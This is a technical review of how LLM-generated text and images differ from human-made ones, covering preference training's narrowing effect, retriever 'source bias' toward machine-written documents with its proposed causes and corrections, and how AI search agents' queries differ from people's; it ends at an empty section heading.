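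Editing by a model can move human writing into the cluster of machine-written text. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), models rewrote personal stories. The originals were widely scattered on measures of spelling patterns and word length, but the rewritten versions lay close together.

*ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) reports about as much stylistic variation among ChatGPT's texts as among human texts, although many people wrote the human texts. ChatGPT's variation did not follow genre, however. Its essays and encyclopedia entries were indistinguishable in style, while the human essays differed clearly from the human entries.

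Machine-generated text also forms more than one cluster. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), reviews by six models formed six separate groups, some wider than others. A component that handles one model's text well may do badly on another's.

Some researchers claim that different models produce similar ideas as well as a similar style. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests and reported that each model repeats itself and that different models give very similar answers. In one example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and nearly all the answers fell into two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver.

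*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of the answers, a weaver in 13.6%, and many rarer images. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics tested. Schaeffer and colleagues objected mainly to the original study's baseline, which compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. When they instead compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded the original threshold for similarity. The original study's pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remains. Neither team collected human answers to the same requests, so their results don't show how much more alike the models' answers are than people's.

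A tight cluster of machine-generated messages may fall in a small part of the range on which a component was validated. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 human test messages fall in that part and the component gets two of them wrong. The measured error rate there is 10%, but with only 20 examples the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. If half of the live traffic falls there, the overall test score is a poor guide to performance in use. Errors would also come in groups, because a component that misjudges one message will probably misjudge near-identical ones.

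The cluster may instead lie just outside the validated range, where human test data give no direct estimate of the component's performance. Which case applies depends on the component as well as the text, because the same essay can be typical in meaning but unusual in style.

### Where the traits come from

A language model begins as a base model, which learns from a huge body of mostly human text to assign a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. If those probabilities were perfect and the program drew words in proportion to them, the output would have the same mixture of styles as the training text. Base models come fairly close. Reinhart and colleagues found that the base versions of Llama 3, Meta's openly available model, used most grammatical features at rates similar to people's. Simple classifiers could tell their text from human text only about 75% of the time, well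 below their accuracy on the versions trained to follow instructions. Base models have faults of their own, such as repetition, and one used the name "Deborah" 308 times in a single document.

Next, the program that runs the model selects words according to sampling settings. Temperature (T) raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. With three candidate words at 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, a temperature of 0.5 changes the probabilities to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, so the program picks the most likely word more often. Another setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely candidates, up to a chosen total probability such as 0.9. Used this way, both settings reduce the rare choices that human writers sometimes make, so they tend to lower perplexity.

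Sampling seems to explain little of the difference in style. Shan and colleagues generated 1,000 documents with a small Llama model at each of three temperatures. A classifier separated them from human text with 82.2% accuracy at a temperature of 0.3 and 79.5% at 1.0.

Most of the difference appears to come from the last stage, in which developers train the base model to be a useful assistant. They usually fine-tune it on example answers, then train it further on preferences, with people or another model judging which of two answers is better. In a common form of preference training, the ideal result follows a simple rule:

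new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

The reward measures how much the judges like an answer, and β sets how strongly training penalizes departures from the base model. Suppose the base model gives a polished answer 40% of the time and a plain one 60%, and the judges choose the polished one in 73% of comparisons. In the usual scoring model, that corresponds to a reward advantage of 1. With β at 0.25, training multiplies the odds of the polished answer by e⁴, or about 55, so a moderate preference among the judges raises its frequency from 40% to about 97%.

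Real training does not reach this ideal, but the evidence shows changes in the same direction. Reinhart and colleagues found that instruction-tuned Llama models write less like humans than the base models do, with more participles and nominalisations and heavier use of a few particular words. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which preference training made outputs less diverse than those of the base model.

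*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows Olmo 3, a model family whose developers publish the intermediate versions, through three parallel lines of training. The same training method reduced diversity by different amounts depending on the training data, so the method is not the only cause. Some of the models write out their reasoning before answering, and suppressing that step did not restore diversity on any task. The narrowing was therefore in the models' weights, the internal numbers set by training, not the answer format. An operator cannot undo it by changing the sampling settings and would have to retrain the model.

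### Limits of the generalisations

The size of a difference between machine and human text is hard to interpret without knowing how much human texts differ from each other. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) therefore divides the gap between machine and human passages by the normal variation between two consecutive passages of human text. Some gaps are small compared with the normal variation within a genre. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that, in scientific writing, a set of linguistic features separated human from machine versions with an AUROC of only 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, and explained about 6% of the variation.

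Models also differ from one another. GPT-4o joined clauses with "and" or "but" less often than people did, while Llama 3 did so more often. Shan and colleagues could identify machine text with over 90% accuracy for seven of their eight models but only 79% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, even though every model received the same kind of prompt. Classifiers that Reinhart and colleagues trained on their own collection did much worse on scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5, and those trained on base-model output did no better than chance. In *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025), most models formed a close group that differed from *New York Times* writers in sentence structure, but they used word-formation rules much as the journalists did.

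Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased the diversity of the models' answers, so an operator who controls the generator can widen the range of inputs that a downstream component receives. The cluster of outputs that one developer measures with a short, generic prompt may differ from the one another developer's component receives.

Text edited by a model differs from both human text and fully generated text. Shan and colleagues had three models edit human documents in 31 ways, which gave 273,420 edited texts. Editing raised lexical diversity slightly but lowered entropy, whereas generation raises both, so editing is not just a weaker form of generation. The clearest sign of editing was lexical density, the share of words that carry content. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that even when models made minimal edits to essays, they used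 31% to 56% fewer pronouns and 40% to 87% more adjectives. People revising the same kind of essay changed the share of every word class by less than 5%. Tests of a component on fully generated text therefore do not cover human text edited by a model, even if the same model produced both.

### Changes over time

These measurements may not hold for newer models. Herbold and colleagues found that the early 2023 version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5 used a less varied vocabulary than students, while the GPT-4 version used a more varied one. Geng and colleagues found a similar reversal for single words. For example, "together" became rarer in arXiv abstracts and then more common again, probably because newer models use it more than older ones did. They also found that abstracts rewritten by newer models shared more wording with the originals, although the gain in similarity of meaning was less clear.

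Human writing has changed as well. Before 2023, biomedical papers from countries where English is not the main language contained far fewer of the words that models overuse than papers from English-speaking countries. Holzwarth and colleagues found that by 2025 the two groups used these words at nearly the same rate. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports a related pattern across the wider web, where variation in the complexity of writing dropped sharply when ChatGPT appeared and kept falling as use of the tools grew. Zhivar Sourati and colleagues later published this work in *Nature Human Behaviour*. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), they analyzed more than 880,000 texts for the published version and concluded that language models make writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning.

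Trott's *Language models and language change* distinguishes two processes that could produce these trends. More of the text in circulation may come from models, or people may pick up the models' habits and use them when writing unaided. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that word counts cannot separate the two, but they expect the second effect to be smaller and slower. Some people also deliberately avoid words such as "delve", which moves human writing away from the models' habits.

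Researchers often take their human samples from before 2022 because they can be certain that people wrote them. If people have since adopted some features of machine text in their own writing, comparing those samples with current machine text exaggerates the gap between how people and models write today. A component that handles those features badly will then also make more errors on messages that people wrote without a model's help.

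### Artifacts in machine-made images

Machine-made images differ from photographs in ways that are often invisible. Many image generators first produce a small grid of numbers, which a network called a decoder enlarges into a full picture. The decoder applies the same operations at regular intervals, which can leave a faint repeating pattern. A Fourier transform, which splits an image into coarse and fine patterns, can reveal it as isolated bright points. Photographs contain other traces, including noise specific to the camera's sensor, which generators have no sensor to produce.

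Visible errors in generated images are better known than the faint patterns. Earlier generators often drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, garbled the lettering on signs or cast shadows in inconsistent directions, and newer ones make these mistakes less often. A picture can look perfect and still contain the faint patterns. An image classifier may respond to such fine detail without its developers knowing, so it may misjudge a generated picture of a dog that any person would recognise.

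Resizing and compression weaken these traces, and most images online have been through both. If the photographs in a test are compressed files and the generated images are not, a difference in scores may come from the file format rather than the generator. Resizing and compressing both groups the same way before the test rules out that explanation.

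## Retrievers and machine-written documents

A retriever should rank documents by how well they answer a query, so two documents with the same content should score about the same whoever wrote them. Many retrievers score the machine-written one higher, a tendency called source bias. Researchers first attributed it to the predictability of machine text. More recent work traces much of it to the human judgements used to train retrievers.

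### How a dense retriever learns relevance

Older search engines match words. BM25, the standard formula, gives a document points for each query word it contains, with more points for rare words. A dense retriever compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers, often 768 of them, computed by a neural network called an encoder. A document's score is usually the dot product of its embedding and the query's, found by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results. Comparing embeddings allows a query about a car that won't start to match a page about flat batteries.

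Most encoders begin as language models such as BERT, trained to guess hidden words in general text. Some developers then add unsupervised training, which needs no human judgements because it treats, for example, two neighbouring sentences as a match. Supervised training uses queries for which people have marked a relevant passage, most often from MS MARCO, a collection of Bing queries.

Both kinds of training are usually contrastive. The program scores one matching passage, the positive, and several others, the negatives, and adjusts the encoder to reduce this loss:

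loss = −ln( e^s⁺ ÷ (e^s⁺ + Σ e^s⁻) )

Here s⁺ is the positive's score, and the sum runs over the negatives' scores s⁻. If the positive scores 2 and two negatives score 1 and 0, the loss is 0.41. Raising the positive's score to 3 reduces the loss to 0.17. The loss falls whenever the positive's score rises relative to the negatives' scores, whether because of its meaning or its style.

The result depends heavily on the choice of negatives. In-batch negatives are the positives of other queries in the same batch. They take no extra work to collect but are easy to reject, since a passage on tax law rarely looks like an answer to a question about flat batteries. Developers often add hard negatives, which are passages that BM25 or another retriever ranks highly for the query but that nobody marked as relevant. Annotators judge only a small part of a large collection, so some hard negatives are actually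 relevant.

### The paired test

A fair test of source bias needs human and machine documents that differ only in their wording. For *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (2023, presented at the KDD conference in 2024), Dai, Zhou and colleagues made such pairs by having Meta's Llama 2 rewrite documents from SciFact (300 test queries and 5,183 scientific abstracts) and NQ320K (7,830 questions from Google users and 109,739 Wikipedia documents). They gave the model only an instruction to rewrite the text, without any query, so it could not tailor the rewrite to a question. Each rewrite kept the relevance label of its original, and the retrievers searched both versions together.

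The test is only fair if the rewrites keep the original meaning. Most pairs had embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.95. For 50 queries from each collection, at least three people compared the two versions without knowing which was which. The majority judged the versions equally relevant in every SciFact case and in 98% of the NQ320K cases. The judges were the researchers and their colleagues, so the check was not fully independent.

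Dai and colleagues measured ranking quality with NDCG@k, which rewards relevant documents near the top of the first k results. With one relevant document, NDCG@5 is 1 if the document comes first, 0.63 if it comes second and 0 if it is not in the top five. They calculated NDCG twice from the same ranked list, once counting only the human versions as relevant and once counting only the machine versions. They then combined the two values:

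relative Δ = (NDCG for human − NDCG for machine) ÷ (½ × (NDCG for human + NDCG for machine)) × 100%

Relative Δ lies between −200% and +200%, and a negative value means that machine versions rank higher. For example, the retriever ANCE put a relevant human abstract first for 15.3% of the SciFact queries and a relevant machine version first for 24.7%. The difference is −9.4 points and the average is 20.0%, so relative Δ is −9.4/20.0, or −47%.

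All four dense retrievers in the study favoured the machine versions in both collections, by 7% to 52% at NDCG@1. The two keyword methods, BM25 and the older TF-IDF, favoured the human versions, perhaps because human queries share more vocabulary with human documents. But the direction varies for keyword methods, as *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) notes, and BM25 had no preference at NDCG@1 when ChatGPT wrote the SciFact versions. Re-rankers, slower models that reorder the first results of another retriever, had a stronger bias towards the machine versions. One of them, monoT5, favoured Llama 2's rewrites by 67% and ChatGPT's by 59%.

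The bias appeared only when retrievers searched both versions together. When Dai and colleagues searched each version of the collection separately, the results were similar. The retriever Contriever put a relevant document first for 54.0% of queries on the human abstracts and 55.7% on the machine-written ones. Testing Contriever on an entirely machine-written collection would not have revealed the bias.

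### The perplexity explanation

Dai and colleagues also found that the machine versions were more predictable to BERT than the originals. They suggested that retrievers built on such models process this text more easily. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) went further in *Perplexity-Trap*, claiming that low perplexity (high predictability) itself causes a document to score higher.

In the first test, Llama 2 rewrote documents at several temperatures, the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Lower temperatures produced text with lower perplexity, and ANCE scored that text higher. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8 in each of three collections. The correlation across individual documents may be weaker, because averaging the documents at each temperature removes most of the variation between them, which tends to push a correlation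 towards −1 or +1.

To rule out small changes in meaning as the explanation, Wang and colleagues then used two-stage regression. The first stage predicts a document's perplexity only from whether a human or a machine wrote it. The second predicts the retriever's score from that predicted perplexity. Across six retrievers and three collections, the estimated effect of perplexity on score was negative in 16 of 18 cases and statistically significant in 10.

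Because there are only two sources, the estimate is in effect the gap in average score between machine and human versions divided by the gap in their average perplexity. If machine versions score 0.3 higher and their perplexity is 0.5 lower, the estimated effect is −0.6. The calculation is valid only if the source affects the score through perplexity alone, as Wang and colleagues assume. If the rewrites also have clearer structure or a different vocabulary, the method attributes the effects of those features to perplexity too.

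They also offered a theoretical reason for the effect:

∂L₂/∂d = K ⊙ ∂L₁/∂d

L₁ is the language-modelling loss, which measures how unpredictable the document is to the model, and L₂ is the negative of the relevance score. The symbol d stands for the embeddings of the document's words, ⊙ multiplies entries in matching positions, and every entry of K is positive. The equation means that a small change to the embeddings that makes the document more predictable also raises its relevance score.

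The proof needs strong assumptions. It assumes that the encoder averages the embeddings of all the words, and that the embedding of a relevant document points in exactly the same direction as the query's. It also assumes that the weights of the model's output layer satisfy a condition close to orthogonality, and that fine-tuning leaves the encoder and that layer as exact inverses of each other. The proof does not cover the many retrievers that use a single summary embedding instead of an average.

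If the explanation is right, a retriever that models language better should be both more accurate and more biased. Wang and colleagues therefore described source bias as inherent in retrievers built on pretrained language models. An inherent bias should be present before the retriever is trained on human relevance judgements.

### Before and after fine-tuning

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, checked this prediction. They noted that the four dense retrievers in the original study had all been fine-tuned on MS MARCO, so its results couldn't show whether the bias came from the models or from that training. They tested four retrievers trained only without supervision, then versions of each fine-tuned on MS MARCO, on human documents from the test collection's own domain, or on Llama 2's rewrites of those documents. The table gives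 relative Δ at NDCG@1, where positive values favour human text. The paper's printed formula omits the factor of ½, but the values in its tables include it, so they are comparable with those of Dai and colleagues.

| Retriever | Test collection | Unsupervised only | After MS MARCO | After human in-domain text | After machine in-domain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | SciFact | +19.9 | −25.5 | −16.5 | −57.1 |
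| Contriever | NQ320K | +17.7 | −22.6 | +96.4 | −49.7 |
| E5 | SciFact | −117.2 | −37.7 | −10.0 | −16.7 |
| E5 | NQ320K | +51.0 | −17.2 | +43.7 | −5.7 |
| AugTriever, TQGen+ version | SciFact | −11.3 | −75.9 | +17.1 | −24.5 |
| AugTriever, TQGen+ version | NQ320K | −95.6 | +7.4 | +46.4 | +16.1 |
| AugTriever, All version | SciFact | +8.4 | −71.4 | −10.2 | −54.8 |
| AugTriever, All version | NQ320K | −91.3 | −5.3 | +32.6 | −3.6 |

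The change is clearest in Contriever. Before fine-tuning on MS MARCO, it ranked a relevant human abstract first for 83 of the 300 SciFact queries and a relevant machine version first for 68. Afterward, the counts were 72 and 93. Its preference also reversed on NQ320K.

The results for the other retrievers were less consistent. After MS MARCO training, seven of the eight favoured machine text, but three of the eight had moved towards human text from an even stronger initial preference for machine text. Some of the large percentages also rest on few queries. The −75.9 for AugTriever comes from 9 queries where a human abstract ranked first and 20 where a machine one did, because MS MARCO training had badly damaged that retriever's accuracy on SciFact. The results are good evidence that source bias is not built into dense retrievers, but weaker evidence that MS MARCO training always shifts their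 preference in the same direction.

Fine-tuning on the human documents of NQ320K made all four retrievers favour human text, while fine-tuning on the rewrites made three of them favour machine text. The preference for human text may have been strong because the training documents came from the same collection used for testing, so the retrievers may have learned the exact human wording. On SciFact, the results were mixed after in-domain training on human documents but favoured machine text in all four cases after training on the rewrites.

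Xion and Nejdl also tested whether perplexity drives relevance scores. They reattached BERT's word-predicting layer to each retriever's encoder to calculate how predictable each document was to that retriever, then counted how often the more predictable version of a pair also received the higher score. If perplexity drove the scores, the share should be well above 50%. It was near or below 50% in every case, and for Contriever on SciFact it was 42.2% before MS MARCO training and 46.1% after. BERT's output layer was never trained together with the fine-tuned encoder, so its estimates of predictability may be poor. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that retrievers simply give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them.

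Similar preferences exist in other media. Xion and Nejdl cite Xu and colleagues, who found that text-to-image search favours AI-generated images, and Gao and colleagues, who found the same for videos.

### Surface artifacts in the training data

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, ran a much larger test, with 13 retrievers and 14 collections in which each human passage had a machine rewrite. Their metric, ΔNDSR@5, covers the first five results, relevant or not. Each rank has a weight, from 1 for the first result down to 0.39 for the fifth, and the metric is the human passages' share of the total weight minus the machine passages' share. It ranges from −1 to +1. A value of −0.1 means machine passages hold 55% of the weight and human passages 45%.

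The five retrievers trained mainly on human relevance labels each favoured machine text in all 14 collections, though not always by a statistically significant margin. Three unsupervised retrievers gave mixed results, as did five general-purpose embedding models trained on many tasks at once. Among the general-purpose models, BCE favoured human text in 12 collections and GTE favoured machine text in 13. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the three unsupervised retrievers on MS MARCO, 38 of the 42 results favoured machine text.

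The rewrites in these collections are mostly shorter than the originals, and some retrievers favour short passages. Huang and colleagues therefore had Qwen2.5, instead of Llama 2, write versions that were longer than the human passages. The bias shrank but remained in 64 of the 70 combinations. This test changed both the length of the rewrites and the model that wrote them.

Huang and colleagues compared the MS MARCO passages that annotators had marked as relevant with the rest of the collection. The relevant passages had lower perplexity, by 0.21 standard deviations, and slightly rarer words. Machine rewrites differed from human passages in the same two ways, with perplexity 0.27 standard deviations lower. Huang and colleagues call such features artifacts because they separate relevant from non-relevant training passages without depending on the query. A retriever that learns to score passages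 with these features higher will also score machine text higher.

Perplexity and word rarity each explain little of a retriever's score on their own. Across about 57.6 million pairs of query and document, the score's correlation with perplexity was between −0.033 and −0.021, and its correlation with word rarity was between 0.003 and 0.012. The strongest of these correlations accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in scores. However, most of those pairs differ widely in meaning, so even a small effect of style could decide the order of two passages with the same meaning. Huang and colleagues also measured only these two features.

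An experiment on human-written documents also suggests that retrievers learn more than relevance. In *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026) added an artificial marker, "[X]", to 90% of the relevant documents and 10% of the others in a small training set. After training, the retrievers had more trouble finding relevant documents that lacked the marker, while BM25 was unaffected.

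They then looked for natural clues of this kind in a widely used retriever. A simple classifier that saw only a document's embedding, and no query, could predict whether annotators had marked the document as relevant better than chance in most collections, though not in SciFact. In most collections, the retriever also had more trouble finding relevant documents that the classifier scored low. The difference persisted among Wikipedia passages matched on features such as length. The favoured documents tended to be self-contained explanations of mainstream topics, while the others included fragments, niche material and step-by-step guides. Valentini and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation in the real collections, and they did not compare human and machine documents. The retriever would probably also favour polished, self-contained machine rewrites.

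### Why training rewards artifacts

Huang and colleagues showed mathematically how contrastive training can build artifacts into the score. Suppose a batch contains one positive and several negatives. The best possible guess about which passage is the positive depends on how much more often each passage would appear as a positive than as a negative for that query. The loss is lowest when the scores reproduce those odds, which requires:

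score(q, d) = ln( P⁺(d | q) ÷ P⁻(d | q) ) + C(q)

P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities of passage d among the positives and negatives for query q. C(q) is the same for every passage, so it does not affect the ranking.

Next, they described each passage by its meaning M and its artifacts A. The probability of a passage with both is the probability of its meaning times the probability of its artifacts given that meaning, so the logarithm splits into two parts:

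score(q, d) = ln( P⁺(M | q) ÷ P⁻(M | q) ) + ln( P⁺(A | q, M) ÷ P⁻(A | q, M) ) + C(q)

The first term depends only on the query and the passage's meaning. The second is zero only if each artifact is equally common in positives and negatives with the same meaning. Otherwise, the retriever with the lowest training loss must take artifacts into account.

Suppose that for a given query and meaning, 60% of the positives and 40% of the negatives have a polished style. A polished passage's score then changes by ln(0.60 ÷ 0.40), or 0.405, and a plain one's by ln(0.40 ÷ 0.60), or −0.405, so the polished passage scores 0.81 higher than a plain one with the same meaning. If 60% of the negatives were polished too, both changes would be zero.

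The artifact term can still vary with the query and the meaning. Huang and colleagues simplify the score to roughly the sum of a meaning term and a separate artifact term, an approximation that is most accurate when differences in style are small. The derivation also assumes unlimited training data and a model flexible enough to represent any score. It shows why a retriever might use whatever artifacts separate the two groups, but it doesn't identify which ones a real retriever uses.

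If artifacts cause the bias, changing the training negatives should change its size. Huang and colleagues trained BERT-based retrievers on MS MARCO, varying only the kind of negatives. In-batch negatives are positives for other queries, so they come from the same pool of human-approved passages as the positives and should have similar artifacts. Hard negatives come from the wider, less polished collection.

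| Negatives in training | Average ΔNDSR@5 | Average NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|
| In-batch only | −0.023 | 0.475 |
| In-batch plus one hard negative per query (standard) | −0.097 | 0.493 |
| Hard negative only | −0.109 | 0.487 |
| Hard negative from other queries' relevant passages | −0.023 | 0.478 |

The bias grew with the mismatch between positives and negatives, as the derivation predicts. In the last row, BM25 still picked a difficult negative for each query, but only from passages that annotators had marked as relevant to other queries. The bias was as low as with in-batch negatives, so the difficulty of the negatives did not cause the bias.

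Removing the mismatch lowered average retrieval quality from 0.493 with standard negatives to 0.475 with in-batch negatives only, and from 0.706 to 0.640 on DL19, a web-search collection. The improvement in bias is smaller than the averages suggest, because positive and negative values in different collections partly cancel. When Huang and colleagues ignored the signs and repeated the training three times, the average bias was 0.041 to 0.053 with in-batch negatives, about half of the 0.085 to 0.099 with standard negatives. They also caution that changing the negatives can change their topics and the number of relevant passages wrongly treated as negatives, so other causes remain possible.

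Huang and colleagues' result for the retriever DPR appears to conflict with Xion and Nejdl's. DPR's supervised training used only Natural Questions, the source of NQ320K, and it favoured machine text in all 14 collections, with an average of −0.263. Xion and Nejdl's retrievers favoured human text after training on NQ320K. The starting models, training setups and metrics all differ, and neither study isolates the reason for the disagreement. Knowing which dataset a retriever was trained on is therefore not enough to predict whether it will favour human or machine text.

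### Correcting the bias

Developers can correct the retriever's scores or embeddings, or they can retrain it. Dai and colleagues retrained two retrievers, adding a penalty to the training loss whenever the machine version of a passage scored higher than the human one. With larger penalties, both retrievers went from favouring machine text to favouring human text, and accuracy on the human-only SciFact collection did not fall.

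Wang and colleagues' method, Causal Diagnosis and Correction (CDC), leaves the retriever unchanged and adjusts each score:

corrected score = original score − β × perplexity

Here β is the effect of perplexity, which they estimated with a two-stage regression on only 128 training examples. It is usually negative, so the correction raises the scores of unpredictable documents. A search engine can calculate each document's perplexity in advance, so the method takes little compute to run.

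CDC reduced the bias in most of Wang and colleagues' tests but sometimes overshot. For the retriever TAS-B on DL19, relative Δ at NDCG@3 went from −49% to −10%, and accuracy rose slightly. For ANCE, it went from −21% to +35%, a larger bias, now toward human text. On SCIDOCS, a collection of scientific papers, CDC took ANCE from almost no bias (−1.6%) to a clear bias toward human text (+26%). Accuracy usually fell by less than two points, but a BERT-based retriever lost almost eight points on a collection about COVID-19.

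Huang and colleagues' alternative removes the typical difference between machine and human passages from the embeddings. In the retrievers they examined, rewriting a passage tended to shift its embedding in a similar direction across collections. This direction also partly matched the average difference between relevant and non-relevant training passages, which further supports their explanation.

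To find the direction, they subtracted the embedding of each human passage from that of its machine version and averaged the results over 1,100 pairs, none from the collection under test. They scaled the average to length 1, giving n, and then changed each passage embedding v as follows:

v′ = v − (v · n) n

For example, suppose n is (0.6, 0.8) and a human passage has the embedding (2, 1). The dot product is 2.0, so the new embedding is (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6), or (0.8, −0.6). Suppose the machine version lies half a unit further along n, at (2.3, 1.4). Its dot product with n is 2.5, so its new embedding is also (0.8, −0.6). Two versions that differ only along n therefore get the same new embedding and the same score for every query.

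Real pairs also differ in other directions, so the projection removes only part of the bias. Averaged over the 14 collections, ANCE kept 13% of its original bias, RetroMAE 39%, coCondenser 53%, TAS-B 62% and DRAGON 68%. The average direction also does not fit every passage; for one in the fact-checking collection FEVER, the rewrite moved the embedding slightly the opposite way (cosine −0.22, compared with an average of +0.15 for that collection).

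The method also reduced the bias on passages from a newer generator, Qwen3-32B, in 23 of 25 combinations of retriever and collection. In a direct comparison on Llama 2's rewrites, the projection left 51% of the original bias on average and CDC left 65%. However, Huang and colleagues do not report retrieval quality after the projection, which might remove information useful for judging relevance.

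### Whether the preference is an error

If two passages have the same meaning, ranking the machine-written one first is not a relevance error, because a searcher who reads only that one loses nothing. Dai and colleagues accept that users may not care who wrote a document if it meets their needs, and Wang and colleagues add that a rewrite may be easier to read. But the human judges in the original study rated the two versions equal in quality for 86% of the SciFact pairs and 90% of the NQ320K pairs.

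The preference can cause errors when two passages differ in meaning, because the retriever may add the same bonus to a machine-written passage that answers the query less well. In the invented example above, a polished passage could outrank a plain one whose meaning term was up to 0.81 higher. Paired tests keep the meaning constant, so they show that a bonus exists but not how often it puts a worse answer first, and none of the four studies of source bias measured that. These errors may matter most in a system that passes only the top few results to a chatbot, since a slightly worse passage can push out the best one.

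A retriever's learned preference for certain documents can also be useful. Valentini and colleagues note that some of the documents their retrievers ranked low, such as badly formatted commercial pages, are unlikely to answer most queries. A developer who removes every effect of style may therefore lose some protection against poor pages. However, the retrievers also ranked practical guides low, and these are often what a searcher needs.

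Search ranking matters to people who write documents, even when a machine-written copy has the same meaning, because the higher result gets more readers. Dai and colleagues see this as the main reason to correct the bias, since a search engine that sends readers to the copy gives people less reason to write the original. Copies can also crowd the results. If a human-written page has four machine rewrites, all five may appear at the top and give the searcher the same answer.

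The size of the preference also depends on the generator. In Wang and colleagues' tests on SciFact, five of six retrievers had a weaker bias towards rewrites by GPT-4 than towards those by Llama 2. The figure for coCondenser went from −13% with Llama 2 to +5% with GPT-4, a slight preference for the human originals. Most of the evidence comes from Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, and all of it from rewrites of human passages. Many machine-written web pages have no human original, so these results may not predict how such pages rank against human pages on the same subject.

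## Search engines and machine-written queries

Source bias arises when machines write the documents. AI agents now also write queries, though nobody has measured what share, and engineers built search engines around the queries that people type. An engine may therefore serve agents badly, or it may serve them well without the usual tests showing it.

### How an agent searches

A search agent is a language model that runs in a loop with a search tool and may write several queries to answer one user request. Suppose a user asks whether the architect of the Sydney Opera House also designed a church. The model writes its reasoning and then a query, such as "Sydney Opera House architect", between special markers. The surrounding program detects the markers, runs the search and adds the top few results to the model's input. The results include the name Jørn Utzon, so the model writes a second query,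 "Jørn Utzon church", and finds Bagsværd Church in Denmark. The loop ends when the model writes an answer or reaches a limit on length or steps.

Two collections from 2026 record such searches. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analyses 14.44 million requests that outside agents sent to DeepResearchGym, an open search service for research, between June and December 2025. The log contains queries and times but not the associated models, prompts or answers. The team grouped the requests into 3.97 million sessions by linking each query to the most closely related recent session from the same internet address.

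Pezzuti and colleagues generated their own log, the Agentic Search Queryset. They gave about 205,000 human questions to three small agents (two versions of Search-R1 and one of AutoRefine) and recorded every query, result and piece of reasoning. The questions came from MS MARCO, HotpotQA (questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles) and Researchy Questions (open-ended questions).

### How the queries differ from human ones

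Agents search more often and faster than people. In older logs of human web searches, sessions averaged 1.7 queries, and 77.6% contained only one. In the DeepResearchGym log of agent searches, 47.8% of sessions contained only one query. Among the longer sessions, 90% had ten queries or fewer, and 89% of the gaps between queries were under a minute.

The number of searches depends heavily on the model. For the 96,448 Researchy Questions, the 7-billion-parameter version of Search-R1 ran about 294,000 searches, or three per question. The 3-billion-parameter version ran about 4,900, or one for every twenty questions, but produced the longest run, at 186 steps. People typically give up after two or three reformulations, according to earlier work that Pezzuti and colleagues cite.

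Query length varies with the task. In the DeepResearchGym log, queries averaged 7.6 words in fact-seeking sessions and 12.7 in analytical ones. In the Queryset, the larger Search-R1 wrote queries about as long as the original MS MARCO and Researchy questions. Its HotpotQA queries averaged 8.3 words and the original questions 15.7, probably because the agent split them into parts. (The paper's text calls the agents' HotpotQA queries slightly longer, but its figures show the opposite.)

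About 5% of the agents' queries contained spelling errors, compared with 16% of the human ones, and the agents used question words such as "who" and "how" 25% to 50% less often. Agents do not all write queries in the same style. In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026) found that two newer agents wrote strings of keywords with quotation marks for exact matches, such as "61,880" football attendance, while Ning and colleagues describe the fact-seeking agents in their log as writing full questions with several conditions.

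The studies disagree most about repetition. Ning and colleagues had a language model label each step from one query to the next, and it classed 32% of the steps as near-duplicates. In fact-seeking sessions the share reached 43% by the ninth step. Pezzuti and colleagues report that agents repeated a query exactly only 5% of the time on Researchy Questions, compared with 12% for people. The human figure is hard to interpret because that collection consists of separate questions. *Semantics Delivery Network* (2026) reports that 30.5% of Search-R1's queries after the first in a task were exact copies of earlier ones. The last two studies both tested Search-R1, so the gap between them probably comes from differences in questions, search backends and counting methods.

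The DeepResearchGym log may also overstate repetition in ordinary use. Only 558 addresses sent the 14.44 million requests, about 26,000 each on average, and 46% of the distinct queries occurred at least four times. This suggests that some researchers ran the same questions repeatedly, perhaps to train agents. Ning and colleagues found that less than 0.4% of a million sampled queries resembled questions in four well-known agent benchmarks. They did not check for questions from HotpotQA or Natural Questions, which developers used to train Search-R1.

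Human search traffic rises and falls with the time of day and the season. Pezzuti and colleagues expect agent traffic to be less predictable, but *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026) reports mixed evidence from a large production platform for AI agents. Agents started 35.8% of the tasks there, and those tasks were spread more evenly over the day than the ones people started. These figures cover all kinds of agent work, including coding, so they are only indirect evidence about search.

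### What search engines assume about their users

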